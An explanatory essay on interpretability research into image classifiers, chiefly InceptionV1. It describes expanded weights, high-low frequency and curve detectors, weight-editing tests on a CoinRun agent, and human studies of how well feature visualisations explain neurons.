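Circuit researchers found neurons in mixed3a, the fourth of the early layers, that respond to black and white. Almost all the large weights into these neurons are negative and come from neurons that detect colours, so the excitatory weights alone reveal very little about the circuit.

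Such a neuron roughly computes "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or colour 3 ...)". Suppose it has a constant of 1 and a weight of −2 from each colour neuron. A grey patch activates none of the colour neurons, so the output is 1. If any one of them has an activation of 0.5, the output falls to 0. The researchers suggest that these neurons may help the network recognise greyscale photographs, which could be more common in some classes than in others.

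One layer later, 3b:208 responds to black and white in the centre of its field. Its five strongest inputs all distinguish black and white from colour, but their joint effect is hard to see from five separate grids. Voss and colleagues therefore use expanded weights, which connect neurons two or more layers apart. They multiply the weights along each path between the two neurons, then add up the products. If a colour neuron inhibits a black-and-white detector with a weight of −2, and that detector excites the centre neuron with a weight of 0.5, the path contributes −1. For 3b:208, the expanded weights from one layer further back show that the inputs together respond to an absence of colour in the centre.

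In practice, a program computes these numbers as gradients through the network, after ignoring each nonlinear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one. Researchers therefore do not need to know how the software stores the weights.

Even ordinary circuit diagrams of InceptionV1 need expanded weights. Before many of its larger convolutions, the network reduces the previous layer to far fewer channels, called a bottleneck, to save computation. Bottleneck neurons are often polysemantic and hard to name, so researchers skip them and multiply the weights on either side to link neurons directly to the wider layer before. The circuits of Olah and colleagues use these expanded weights, so they already leave out one step at which the network replaces negative totals with zero.

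### A feature that nobody expected

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that detect fine patterns beside coarse ones, and reports that the researchers would not have predicted such a detector. A sceptic could more easily suspect that researchers found wheel and snout detectors because they expected to, since anyone could have guessed that a photograph classifier would contain them. Many of the photographs that activate one of these high-low frequency neurons show a sharp, textured object against a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird. Others show a change of texture without an edge between objects, such as the text of a watermark.

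A network could build these detectors in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that already have an orientation, or it could take earlier neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture in any orientation and weight them so that each kind is on one side. The weights show that the network does the second. Most of the inputs to 3a:110 fall into two groups, one that excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and one that does the opposite. One group appears to respond to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. The same two groups feed all the detectors in the family, with the weights rotated to match each detector's orientation.

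People can easily see groups where there are none, so the researchers checked theirs with a factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights as mixtures of a few patterns. This produced two patterns, and feature visualisation of the corresponding directions gave a generic fine texture and a generic coarse one. The researchers then measured how each direction responded to artificial textures of known frequency. One responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and orientation hardly mattered for either.

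This evidence is good because testing the names with artificial textures did not require anyone to interpret a picture. One complication is that the two patterns may be so clear in InceptionV1 partly because the bottleneck before mixed3a has a structure very similar to the factorisation, although Schubert and colleagues recovered a similar pair from other networks, including some without such a bottleneck. Another is neuron 181 in the layer conv2d2. Its picture shows a contrast between textures, which suggests that it should excite 3a:70 along a strip down the middle, but the weights show that it contributes to 3a:70 mainly as one more detector of fine texture.

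The next layer uses these detectors mostly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest weights from them, eight take part in some sort of boundary detection. Many later neurons respond roughly the same whichever side has the fine pattern. A neuron can also use inhibition to treat the absence of a change in texture as evidence that an object continues.

Schubert and colleagues found similar high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. Animals may have a comparable feature, as some neuroscientists suggested to Olah and colleagues in 2020. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded cells in the visual cortex of mice, trained a network to predict their responses, generated varied images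 for each cell and showed these to the same mice. Many cells responded to a fine texture in one part of the visual field, even when the texture shifted, but only to a particular coarse pattern in the other part. The match is loose, since the high-low frequency detectors have no such fixed pattern on their coarse side. Even so, the result makes it a little less likely that the feature is just a quirk of image classifiers.

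### When expanded weights cancel

The boundary detectors that use this family are the case of cancellation mentioned earlier. High-low frequency detectors of both directions excite neuron 3b:345, which responds to vertical boundaries. It therefore responds to a difference in fine texture between left and right, whichever side has more, much as the two hidden neurons in the earlier example gave the absolute value of x. In the expanded weights, the contributions from the two directions again cancel, so fine texture appears to have no effect on the boundary detector.

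*Visualizing Weights* shows that neuron 89 of conv2d2 strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors that feed the boundary detector 3b:345, but that this influence cancels out in the expanded weights between neuron 89 and 3b:345. In the real network, fine texture excites the boundary detector in some contexts and inhibits it in others. A blank grid of expanded weights can therefore mean either no influence or two strong influences that cancel.

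As remedies, Voss and colleagues list computing the gradient between the two neurons for a particular image, looking for the largest gradient that any input can produce, and sorting the gradients from many images into a few typical cases. All three bring back some dependence on inputs, which reading the weights was supposed to avoid.

### How many neurons have names

The circuit researchers sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. They placed each neuron using feature visualisations, dataset examples, and its weights from the previous layer and to the next.

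The families become more complex from layer to layer. Most neurons in the first layer detect edges or contrasts of colour, as in other vision networks, although InceptionV1's are messier than usual. The second layer contains edge detectors that tolerate small shifts and respond whichever side of the edge is dark. About a quarter of the neurons in the third layer detect lines, and others detect tiny curves and corners. The fourth layer adds the black-and-white and high-low frequency detectors, along with detectors for small circles and triangles. The fifth layer has detectors for object boundaries, spirals, curves, crude heads and patches of parting fur.

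A family name is useful when its members behave alike, because an explanation of one detector then applies to the others with a change of orientation. Extending an explanation this way is less reliable for the many families that the researchers regarded as categories of convenience. The fifth layer was especially hard to sort because many of its neurons respond to something more complex than lines and textures but less specific than a particular object. Some seem to partly detect an animal's body part but also respond to much else.

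Olah's estimate that about 3,000 of 10,000 neurons were well understood, including 80% of those in the early layers, comes from the same project. If the early layers are these five, 80% is about 845 neurons, which leaves about 2,150 well-understood neurons among the roughly 8,900 in later layers, or about a quarter. The figures rest on the judgement of the people who had named the neurons, and Olah says in the same talk that no human being understands any non-trivial neural network. Someone could have a good idea of what 3,000 neurons respond to and still be unable to explain how the network reaches an answer.

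### A game-playing agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, tried similar methods on a network that plays the video game CoinRun. The player runs and jumps through a randomly generated level, avoiding enemies and buzzsaws, to collect a coin at the end. At each moment, the network receives a single 64-by-64-pixel image and outputs a value and probabilities for the available actions. The value estimates the chance of completing the level, discounted for time.

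Feature visualisation failed almost completely, producing what the researchers call "featureless clouds of color" beyond the first layer. They changed the amount of random movement, penalised extreme colours, tried other objectives, retrained the network on more varied graphics and added noise to the images, but none of this noticeably helped. They think the game requires very little visual ability. A network can play well by recognising small configurations of pixels. Such shortcuts may behave unpredictably on the unusual images that an optimiser produces.

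So they named the features from dataset examples. They collected a few thousand images from play, used a factorisation to find the main directions in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, and looked at the image patches that activated each direction most. Their handwritten labels include "Coin", "Buzzsaw obstacle" and the more ambiguous "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". To connect the features with the value, they used attribution, which divides an output for one particular image among the activations that produced it. This method explains single cases instead of giving a general reading of the weights. In one case the value briefly fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw.

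The researchers then tested their names by editing weights. If v is the direction for buzzsaws, they multiplied the weights of the next layer by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²,

where I is the table that leaves every activation unchanged. The multiplication removes the part of the activations that lies along v. In this network the directions were close to single neurons, so the edit nearly amounts to setting one neuron's outgoing weights to zero. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what had caused each failure:

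| Version | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit increased failures from buzzsaws about 34-fold and left other kinds of failure almost unchanged, which strongly supports the name. The other edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. However, the network with the buzzsaw edit still avoided many more buzzsaws than the original network did when it could not see them at all. Repeated editing never made it more than about 50% blind by this measure without damaging its other abilities. The feature's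 name was accurate, but the network must also have other ways to detect buzzsaws.

The study also found that whether features can be interpreted, and so named, depends on how many levels a network is trained on. Hilton and colleagues trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of the researchers judged what share of each network's features were interpretable. Averaged over two networks and both judges, the share rose from 20% with 100 levels to about 84% with 100,000. But for one network trained on 100 levels, one judge accepted 52.5% of the features and the other only 8.75%. The researchers call the scoring subjective and treat the results as illustrative. Even in the well-trained network, they found the other layers much harder to interpret than the one they had chosen.

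### Neat examples and small weights

Researchers choose to publish the circuits they can explain. Hilton and colleagues label several of their examples as cherry-picked. For the early layers of InceptionV1, the circuit researchers let readers open any neuron and see its 50 strongest connections to the layers before and after it, which gives sceptics something to check. Readers who have only the car and dog-head diagrams can't tell how many other neurons looked just as promising but led to nothing.

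Each diagram is also selective, usually leaving out the many small weights. In the invented example, a third input with a weight of 0.05 in every cell would have a size of only 0.15, ranking far below the window neuron at 1.01 and the wheel neuron at 1.16. But if it were active at all nine positions, it would add 0.45, and six such inputs would add 2.7, more than the upright car's total of 2.4. Whether this happens depends on how often the weak inputs are active together, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

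Hamblin and colleagues ask what justifies drawing the car neuron with three inputs, and how much its activations would change if the network had only those connections. They tested 60 randomly chosen neurons in each of several classifiers, though not the car neuron itself. For each neuron, they removed more and more of the grids that lead to it, in all earlier layers, and compared its activations before and after on 2,000 photographs. They chose which grids to keep either by the size of the weights or by gradient-based scores that estimate how much the neuron's response depends on each grid.

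Choosing connections by gradient-based scores preserved the activations better than choosing them by weight size in every network. One reason is that a large weight several layers back has little effect if the path from it to the neuron passes through a very small weight. The usual ranking by weight size can therefore include connections that hardly matter and leave out others that do, especially when a circuit extends over several layers.

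A small diagram was adequate for some neurons. Hamblin and colleagues reduced the circuit for one neuron in AlexNet from 12,864 grids to 13, and the neuron's activations still correlated highly with the originals. This means the neuron ranks photographs in much the same way as before, though the overall strength of its response may have changed. Other neurons lost their original behaviour quickly as the researchers removed grids. A diagram with a few inputs may therefore be nearly complete for one neuron and seriously incomplete for another. Both can look equally convincing, so whoever draws one has to measure how complete it is.

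## Testing whether a name is right, with curve detectors as the example

A complete circuit diagram can still be wrong if its neurons are misnamed. Circuit researchers have tested the name "curve detector" more thoroughly than any other. They gave it to ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth of InceptionV1's early layers. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, considers these probably the best characterised neurons in the network. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, at one orientation.

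The researchers chose curves because they hoped to persuade sceptics. Nearly everyone in the field accepts that image classifiers contain edge detectors, but many doubt that they contain detectors for ears or cars. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges. They are also easy to draw, which allows controlled experiments, and the neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, so a researcher can trace every connection back to the input.

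### Four claims in one name

"Curve Detectors" distinguishes four claims that someone may be making by calling neuron 3b:379 a curve detector. Causality means that curves themselves activate the neuron, rather than something that accompanies curves in photographs. Generality means that it responds to many kinds of curves, whatever their radius, colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that it has no meaningful second function. Family means that all ten curve detectors together cover every orientation.

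A neuron can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. A clock detector would respond strongly to many photographs containing curves, but would fail on causality. A neuron that responded to both curves and car doors would pass on causality but fail on purity.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments for the name "curve detector". Several use standard methods from visual neuroscience, and all seven kinds of argument can also be applied to features other than curves.

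| Argument | What the researcher does | Claim it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Optimises images to activate the neuron | Causality, and to some extent purity |
| Dataset examples | Examines photographs that activate it strongly or moderately | Purity |
| Synthetic images | Draws curves and varies their properties | Generality, and also causality |
| Joint tuning | Rotates photographs and records the whole family | Family |
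| Implementation | Reads the weights from earlier neurons | Causality and purity |
| Use | Reads the weights to later neurons | None directly, but shows whether later layers treat the neuron as a curve detector |
| Handwritten weights | Builds the same detector by hand | Causality, by showing that the proposed mechanism works |

### Optimised pictures and drawn curves

Every optimised picture for these neurons contains a curve, even when the diversity term pushes the pictures to differ. As with the dog-head neuron 4b:409, this is good evidence that the pictured pattern causes the response.

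Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so photographs alone would not have shown whether the neuron detects clocks or curves. To find out what in a photograph activated it, the researchers used attribution, as in the CoinRun study. They calculated each earlier neuron's contribution to the total by multiplying its activation by its weight. They then optimised an image to activate the earlier neurons in proportion to their contributions. The resulting images showed curves, which suggests that 3b:379 responds to the round outline of a clock and not to clocks as such.

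Drawings test this more directly because they can show a plain arc on a plain background, without an object such as a clock. The researchers had a program draw curves at many orientations and radii and recorded the activation for each. The best drawings activated curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset, and had much the same orientation and curvature as each neuron's optimised picture. The researchers also varied the colour of the curves and filled in the shapes, and the results supported their view that the neurons largely ignore such details.

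The neuron might respond to any outline that runs in roughly the right direction, so the researchers also tested it with drawings of angles. An angle activated the neuron when one side lay along the direction of the preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. They then rounded the corner in stages, and the strongest response rose at every stage. Straight edges also produce a partial response within a narrow band of orientations. This fits the name if a straight edge counts as a curve of infinite radius, though a reader who took "curve detector" literally would not expect it.

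Changes in the drawings' orientation or curvature that a person can barely see also sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. The claim of generality therefore holds for the broad trend but not for every pair of similar curves. The experiment varied only these two properties, and the researchers suspect that the full space of pixel values contains worse cases.

### What 3b:379 does on ordinary photographs

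Purity is harder to establish because a second function could appear in images that nobody thought to draw. The researchers studied one neuron, 3b:379, across its whole range of activations. Its total before the nonlinearity averages about −200, so it is usually well below the level needed to produce any output. It activates in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and stronger activations become rarer roughly exponentially.

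In an exponential distribution with mean μ, 63% of the values lie below μ and only 5% lie above 3μ. A plausible reason for this pattern is that a clean arc of the right size and orientation is rare at any given spot in a photograph, while faint, flattened or slightly rotated approximations are common.

The researchers then asked a person to judge what the images contained. They took the same number of images from each band of activation, with bands 100 units wide, and Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. He used four categories:

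- a curve across most of the image, in an orientation close to that of the neuron's optimised picture
- an imperfect curve, for example one that was too flat or had an angle in it
- an image with no curve
- an opposing curve, more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation.

The labels separated clearly when he compared them with the activations. Strong activations corresponded to curves, and weak ones to imperfect curves or nothing he could identify. The most negative totals, which produce no output, corresponded to opposing curves.

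This result is weaker evidence for the name once we account for how often each level of activation occurs. The researchers sampled the same number of images from every activation band, but weak activations vastly outnumber strong ones in the dataset. Strong activations are too rare to see on a plot of probability. Most images that would count as curves also appear to activate the neuron weakly or not at all. There are so many images in this range that even a small percentage of curves, or of labelling errors, outnumbers all the strong activations. For this reason the researchers did not report recall, the share of all curves that the neuron detects.

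They preferred to measure how much each level of activation contributes to the neuron's average output. If p(a) is the probability of activation a, the average is

E[a] = Σ a · p(a),

and the contribution of one level is a · p(a). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron is silent at 890 of 1,000 image positions. At 100 positions without a curve it has an activation of 10, and at the remaining 10 positions, which contain clear curves, it has an activation of 120. Curves then account for 10 of the 110 active positions, or 9%. But they supply 1,200 of the 2,200 units of activation, or 55%.

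The measured result for 3b:379 is also 55% for curves and imperfect curves combined. The researchers regard this as a conservative measure that supports the name. They weight by activation because a later neuron multiplies the activation by a weight, so an activation of 120 changes its total twelve times as much as an activation of 10. Strong activations matter even more where the network passes on only the largest value in a neighbourhood.

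The two measures answer different questions. When 3b:379 is slightly active, the photograph usually does not contain a clear curve. Curves do account for most of the neuron's influence on later layers, but by a fairly small majority, since 45% of the activation comes from images that the labeller did not put in either curve category. Reading a circuit depends on that influence, so the choice of measure seems right.

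The researchers attribute this remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. When the researchers visualised the inputs' contributions for the doubtful images, many showed subtle curves that he had missed. The researchers suggest that the neuron may be better than a person at finding such curves.

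That is possible, but the check is less independent than it looks. The pictures are built from the earlier neurons that excited or inhibited 3b:379, and the most important of these detect lines and small curves. The positive weights from the early curve detectors also lie along an arc. A photograph could therefore produce a picture with a curve in it just because it activated 3b:379, even if a person would find no curve in the photograph.

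Cammarata labelled the images without seeing the activations, so he could not fit his labels to them. But he knew the hypothesis, and two of his categories depended on how closely an image resembled the neuron's optimised picture. A second labeller with no stake in the result would have shown how much the 55% depends on one person's judgement. In the CoinRun study, for example, two judges accepted very different shares of the features in one network.

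Olah and his colleagues accept that their arguments do not fully exclude other kinds of stimulus, but they conclude that any others must be rare or produce weaker activations. Weak activations still matter, because they are so common that together they supply much of the neuron's output.

The pictures also show short lines at right angles to the curve, like the spokes of a wheel, and the neurons respond slightly more to curves that have them. The researchers call this combing and have found it in several networks, but they have not explained it. It may reflect the curves that are common in photographs, help the network detect fur, or be a side effect of how the network builds these detectors. If it helps detect fur, the neurons have a modest second function that their name doesn't describe.

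Whether a neuron is pure also depends on what it is called. In the next layer, 4a:406 seems to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Calling it a "tilted circle detector" explains most of the extra responses that the name "curve detector" leaves unexplained.

### Whether the ten neurons cover every orientation

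To test the claim that curve detectors form a family, the researchers took photographs that activated one detector and rotated them. As the photographs turned, that detector's activation gradually fell and the detector for the next orientation became active. Each detector responded most strongly at its preferred angle, and its response fell off smoothly on either side. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing, because only the orientation of the photographs changed.

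The evidence that the ten curve detectors cover all 360 degrees is weaker. Evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, but their actual spacing leaves two large gaps and some smaller ones. The researchers thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond at two different orientations, partly filled these gaps. Gorton repeated the test with drawn curves and found further curve features, spread over several neurons, in orientations that none of the ten covered. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, concludes that the neurons coarsely sample a single continuous representation of orientation. So the name "curve detector" still fits each neuron, but the ten are not the complete set of the network's curve features.

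### Reading the weights and writing them by hand

The remaining arguments use the weights. The layer before mixed3b contains simpler, smaller curve detectors. Olah and colleagues looked at the 5 by 5 grids of weights that connect them to the full detectors. When the two neurons have similar orientations, the positive weights form an arc, surrounded by weights that are negative or close to zero. The later neuron thus adds up evidence for small pieces of curve at each point along a larger one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation inhibit it at the same points. The whole pattern rotates with the orientation of the later detector.

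This supports causality in a way that pictures cannot, because it explains how a curve in the image produces the activation. It also gives some support for purity, because the researchers found no sign of a second cause in the large weights, though they say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights. The curve detectors also feed into later neurons that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as one would expect if the name is right.

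Olah acknowledged in his 2020 talk that people can fool themselves about what they see in a grid of weights. One of his two safeguards was to rebuild the curve detectors by hand. He borrowed the idea of a clean-room reimplementation from software, where engineers write a program from a description of what another program does, without copying its code. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) present the result in *Curve Circuits* and call it an artificial artificial neural network. Olah built it and Cammarata extended it.

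A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers. Rohin Shah, in issue 142 of his *Alignment Newsletter*, puts the size at about 50,000 parameters and says that one author chose the values without looking at the original network. The construction follows these steps:

1. Filters in the early layers detect edges at different orientations.
2. The program combines these into rough line detectors.
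3. Rough line detectors combine into better line detectors and small curve detectors.
4. Lines and small curves combine into full curve detectors.

At each step, a neuron receives positive weights from simpler shapes along the tangent of the shape it is meant to detect. The detectors in each family are rotated copies of one another, so nobody had to choose 50,000 numbers separately. Shah estimates that this kind of symmetry reduces how much there is to understand by a factor of about 50.

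The researchers showed both networks drawn curves of many radii and orientations, and the handwritten detectors responded approximately as the natural ones did. This is a demanding test because a vague explanation does not specify any weights. If the researchers had been badly wrong about how lines become curves, their network should have failed, however skilled they were at interpreting pictures.

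The match was imperfect, however. According to Shah, the handwritten detectors could not handle variations in colour and texture as the originals do. The handwritten version therefore reproduced the part of the mechanism that detects the shape, but not the part that makes the neuron general. The comparison also used drawings of curves, so the two networks could agree on every drawing even if a natural curve detector also responded to some unrelated pattern in photographs. The experiment shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but it provides little evidence about whether the natural neurons respond only to curves.

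The test is also less independent than the clean-room label suggests. In software, the people who write the new program are normally not the people who examined the old one. Olah and Cammarata had both spent a long time studying the original curve circuits, so they could have remembered details of the weights without looking them up. Remembering such details would not make the network work by accident, however.

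### Removing a neuron to see what changes

Olah's other safeguard was to edit a circuit and check whether the network's behaviour changed as it should if the neurons' names were right. He gave the example of removing the neuron for right-facing heads and necks, after which InceptionV1 misclassified right-facing animals.

Most of the curve experiments change the image and measure the neuron's response, whereas the edit changes the neuron and measures the network's answer, so it tests what the network does with the activation. A neuron could respond perfectly to right-facing heads and still make no difference to any classification, and pictures would not reveal this. The edit also tested the direction in the name. If removing the neuron had harmed the classification of left-facing and right-facing animals equally, "right-facing" would have been a doubtful description of its role.

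Olah's slide gives this result in one sentence. To judge it fully, we would want the error rates for animals facing each way before and after the removal, like the counts for each cause of failure in the CoinRun experiment. We would also want to know how often removing another neuron of similar strength has a similar effect. Even with these figures, the edit would not show that the neuron is pure, because it could also matter for something besides right-facing heads.

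Olah and colleagues argue that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. This makes a claim about a circuit falsifiable, although it covers far less than a claim about the whole network.

### A feature of the network in the mouse brain

Another test is to look for similar cells in animals, though so far this has concerned high-low frequency detectors more than curves. If these neurons detect something generally useful for vision, rather than a pattern researchers have imposed on one classifier, animals might have them too. Olah and his colleagues wrote in 2020 that it would be extremely strong evidence if biologists found a previously unknown feature that researchers had predicted from artificial networks, and they mentioned high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

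Ding and colleagues found their loose counterpart in mice with a method closely related to feature visualisation. They could not compute gradients through a living brain, so they used networks trained to predict the cells' responses to 5,100 photographs. For each cell, they searched for the image with the highest predicted response, then generated 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping the predicted response to at least 85% of that maximum. This is much like optimising with a diversity term, except that the final target is a biological cell.

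When the mice saw the images, their cells responded to the varied images at an average of 75% of the level for their best image, fairly close to the prediction. Random alterations that stayed closer to the best image produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, so the cells were not simply responding to anything similar to their best image.

In about 77% of a random sample of 1,200 cells, the texture that could shift had finer detail than the fixed pattern in the other part of the cell's field. In about 5%, the fixed pattern had finer detail. Ding and colleagues also used their model to predict responses to outlines of birds filled with one striped pattern against a background of another. For 99.1% of the cells, the best image contained a boundary between two patterns. The patterns differed only in fineness for 39.2% of cells, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%.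 The researchers write that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors.

This partially confirms the 2020 suggestion, since the experiment found a clear connection between the two parts of a cell's field and the fineness of detail, when it could have found none. The two cases still differ. The network's neurons do not require the fixed pattern, and in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* the feature belongs to a small specialised group of neurons, whereas in the mouse it is a tendency across most of the sampled cells. The results on bird outlines also come from the model, not from recordings of mice viewing the outlines.

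The two research programmes were also not entirely separate. Sophia Sanborn, who co-wrote the mouse study, had discussed links with neuroscience with the circuit researchers, who thank her in *Zoom In*. However, the search did not assume a contrast between fine and coarse detail, which reduces the risk that the researchers found it because they were looking for it. The result is still an indirect test of a name. It makes the category more credible but cannot show that a particular neuron in InceptionV1, such as 3a:110, belongs in it.

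### The cost of one well-tested name

The circuit researchers expected the curve family to take a week, but they spent months on it and eventually divided the work among several articles. The family's ten neurons are less than 1% of the 1,056 in the early layers of InceptionV1, and about 0.1% of the roughly 10,000 that Olah counted. Adding the fifteen high-low frequency detectors, which went through several of the same tests, brings the total to only about 2.4% of the early neurons.

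Curves were also an unusually convenient case. A short program can draw them, and an explanation of one detector largely carries over to its rotated copies. To test a dog-head detector with synthetic images, a researcher needs a three-dimensional model of a dog. Olah and his colleagues found that several of their methods take much more effort for such neurons, although reading the weights remains fairly easy. Shah praised the handwritten network but noted that it has 50,000 parameters, while large language models have billions. He also wondered whether language has any counterpart to the symmetry that saved so much work.

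The researchers reply that months of work are seldom necessary. They say they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that optimised pictures together with photographs usually reveal a family's main function. The long investigation of curves largely confirmed the first impression. But one family, which they chose partly because it was easy to study, is not enough to establish how often a quick name is right. First impressions of the fur neuron 4a:143 and the tilted-circle neuron 4a:406 were both misleading. Estimating how often such mistakes occur would require choosing neurons at random from the roughly 3,000 that Olah considered well understood, and testing each name about as thoroughly as the researchers tested "curve detector".

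## Experiments on what people learn from the pictures

Nick Cammarata had studied curve detectors for months before he sorted 800 images by hand. Other researchers have tested whether people can predict what an unfamiliar neuron will do from pictures of it. The experimenter finds the right answer by running the network, so nobody has to judge whether a picture makes sense.

### Choosing between two photographs

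Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believed to be the first test of this kind on neurons inside a network and not just on its outputs. Participants saw two photographs, one from each extreme of a neuron's activations, and had to choose the one that activates the neuron strongly. In two of the three conditions, they also saw reference images for the same neuron, nine with very high activation and nine with very low activation. The references were optimised pictures in one condition, made with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert and its diversity term, and dataset examples in the other. The third condition had no references.

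Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took part in the first experiment. They judged 45 neurons of InceptionV1. The researchers had drawn 36 of these at random from across the network and picked the other nine because they looked interpretable. Participants chose correctly in 82 ± 4% of trials with optimised pictures and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Without reference pictures, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident.

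If participants either knew the answer or guessed with a 50% chance of being right, the 82% accuracy with optimised pictures means that they knew it in 64% of trials, and the 92% accuracy with photographs means that they knew it in 84%. The optimised pictures were therefore quite informative, but less so than the photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of references and compared experts with lay participants, finding no significant difference between the two groups. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was about 65% for an optimised picture and 73% for a photograph. Of the conditions in both experiments, this one is closest to a circuit diagram, which usually shows one small picture for each neuron. With the full set of eighteen references, accuracy was again about 91% for photographs but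 only 72% for optimised pictures, ten points lower than in the first experiment. The second experiment used different neurons, none of them hand-picked, but hand-picked neurons had not been significantly easier than random ones in the first experiment.

Participants also rated how intuitive the optimised pictures were as an explanation of the photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was near the middle and individual ratings varied widely, even though the pictures they rated were for three neurons from the hand-picked set. A few people said the pictures were exhausting to understand.

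One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how a network behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but the task does not solve the problem of neuron 4b:409. Someone who sees nine photographs of dogs' heads will choose the test photograph with a dog's head in it, and will be right whether the neuron detects heads, snouts or fur. Participants can therefore succeed by knowing what usually accompanies a strong activation, without knowing what causes it. The test photographs also came from the extremes of a set of 50,000, so the experiment did not test weak and moderate activations, which made up much of the output of the curve detector 3b:379.

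### Covering part of a photograph

Reviewers and audiences raised the question of causes, and the same group designed a second task to address it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, reasoned that someone who knows what causes an activation should be able to predict what happens when part of the image disappears. They prepared each question as follows:

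1. Take a photograph that strongly activates the neuron.
2. Cover part of it with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels, and find the positions of the square that leave the activation lowest and highest.
3. Show the participant both covered copies and ask which one activates the neuron more.

A participant who has worked out that the neuron responds to snouts should choose the copy in which the snout is still visible.

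The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing service, and used five conditions with 50 people in each. One group saw nine optimised pictures, and another saw nine dataset examples. A third saw a mixture of the two, and a fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most for the neuron's activation. The last group saw no reference images. Each person answered 18 main questions about neurons from nine layers of InceptionV1. The researchers discarded data from anyone who failed checks on attention and effort.

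Accuracy was 68 ± 4% with optimised pictures and 60 ± 3% with no references. With the other three kinds of reference, it was between 66 ± 3% and 67 ± 3%. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the rest.

People scored 68% with the optimised pictures and 60% without references, which is good evidence that the pictures help, though not by much. People without references did better than chance because they could guess that the main object in a photograph matters. The researchers also scored some fixed rules that ignore the neuron. Choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object gave 63%, and so did choosing the copy in which the square covers the more uniform area. People who saw the optimised pictures therefore did about five points better than a sensible rule that uses no information about the neuron.

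The gap of one or two points between optimised pictures and the alternatives is too small to interpret. The paper's own figures for the optimised pictures differ by a point, with 68% in the abstract and 67% in the results section. But a non-significant difference does not show that the methods are equally good. With margins of 4 and 3 points, the margin on the difference is about √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. If the observed gap is one point, the data are compatible with optimised pictures being anything from six points better than photographs to four points worse. The experiment found no sign of the large advantage one would expect if the pictures isolated causes and the photographs didn't.

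The task may also have been too hard for any reference to help much. Two researchers who had designed the task answered all the questions and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd. The blurred photographs, which practically point to the important patch, did not improve accuracy either. Accuracy tended to rise when the two covered copies differed more in activation, and in some questions they differed little. If half the questions could be answered only by guessing, someone with perfect knowledge of the neuron would score only 75% on average.

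The square's fixed size and shape also limit the precision of the test, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. It would cover about 16% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels, enough to hide a small dog's snout and eyes together, whereas an experiment on 4b:409 would need to remove the snout and leave the eyes. So the result counts against the general claim that these pictures show an ordinary viewer what causes a neuron to respond, but it does not refute what Olah concluded about one neuron after a longer look with other evidence. It is harder to reconcile with his advice to use both kinds of image, since the group that saw the mixture did no better than the others.

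The researchers also measured how much participants agreed with one another, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Average values were no higher than about 0.40, and people who had seen optimised pictures agreed relatively little with one another. This may matter more than accuracy for a team that uses pictures as a shared vocabulary, because it suggests that two people can look at the same nine pictures and form different ideas of the neuron.

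### Larger models and automatic judges

Both experiments used a network from 2014, and later networks might have been easier to understand. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), on which Zimmermann also worked, found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made the neurons more interpretable to people. This result does not cover vision models released since then.

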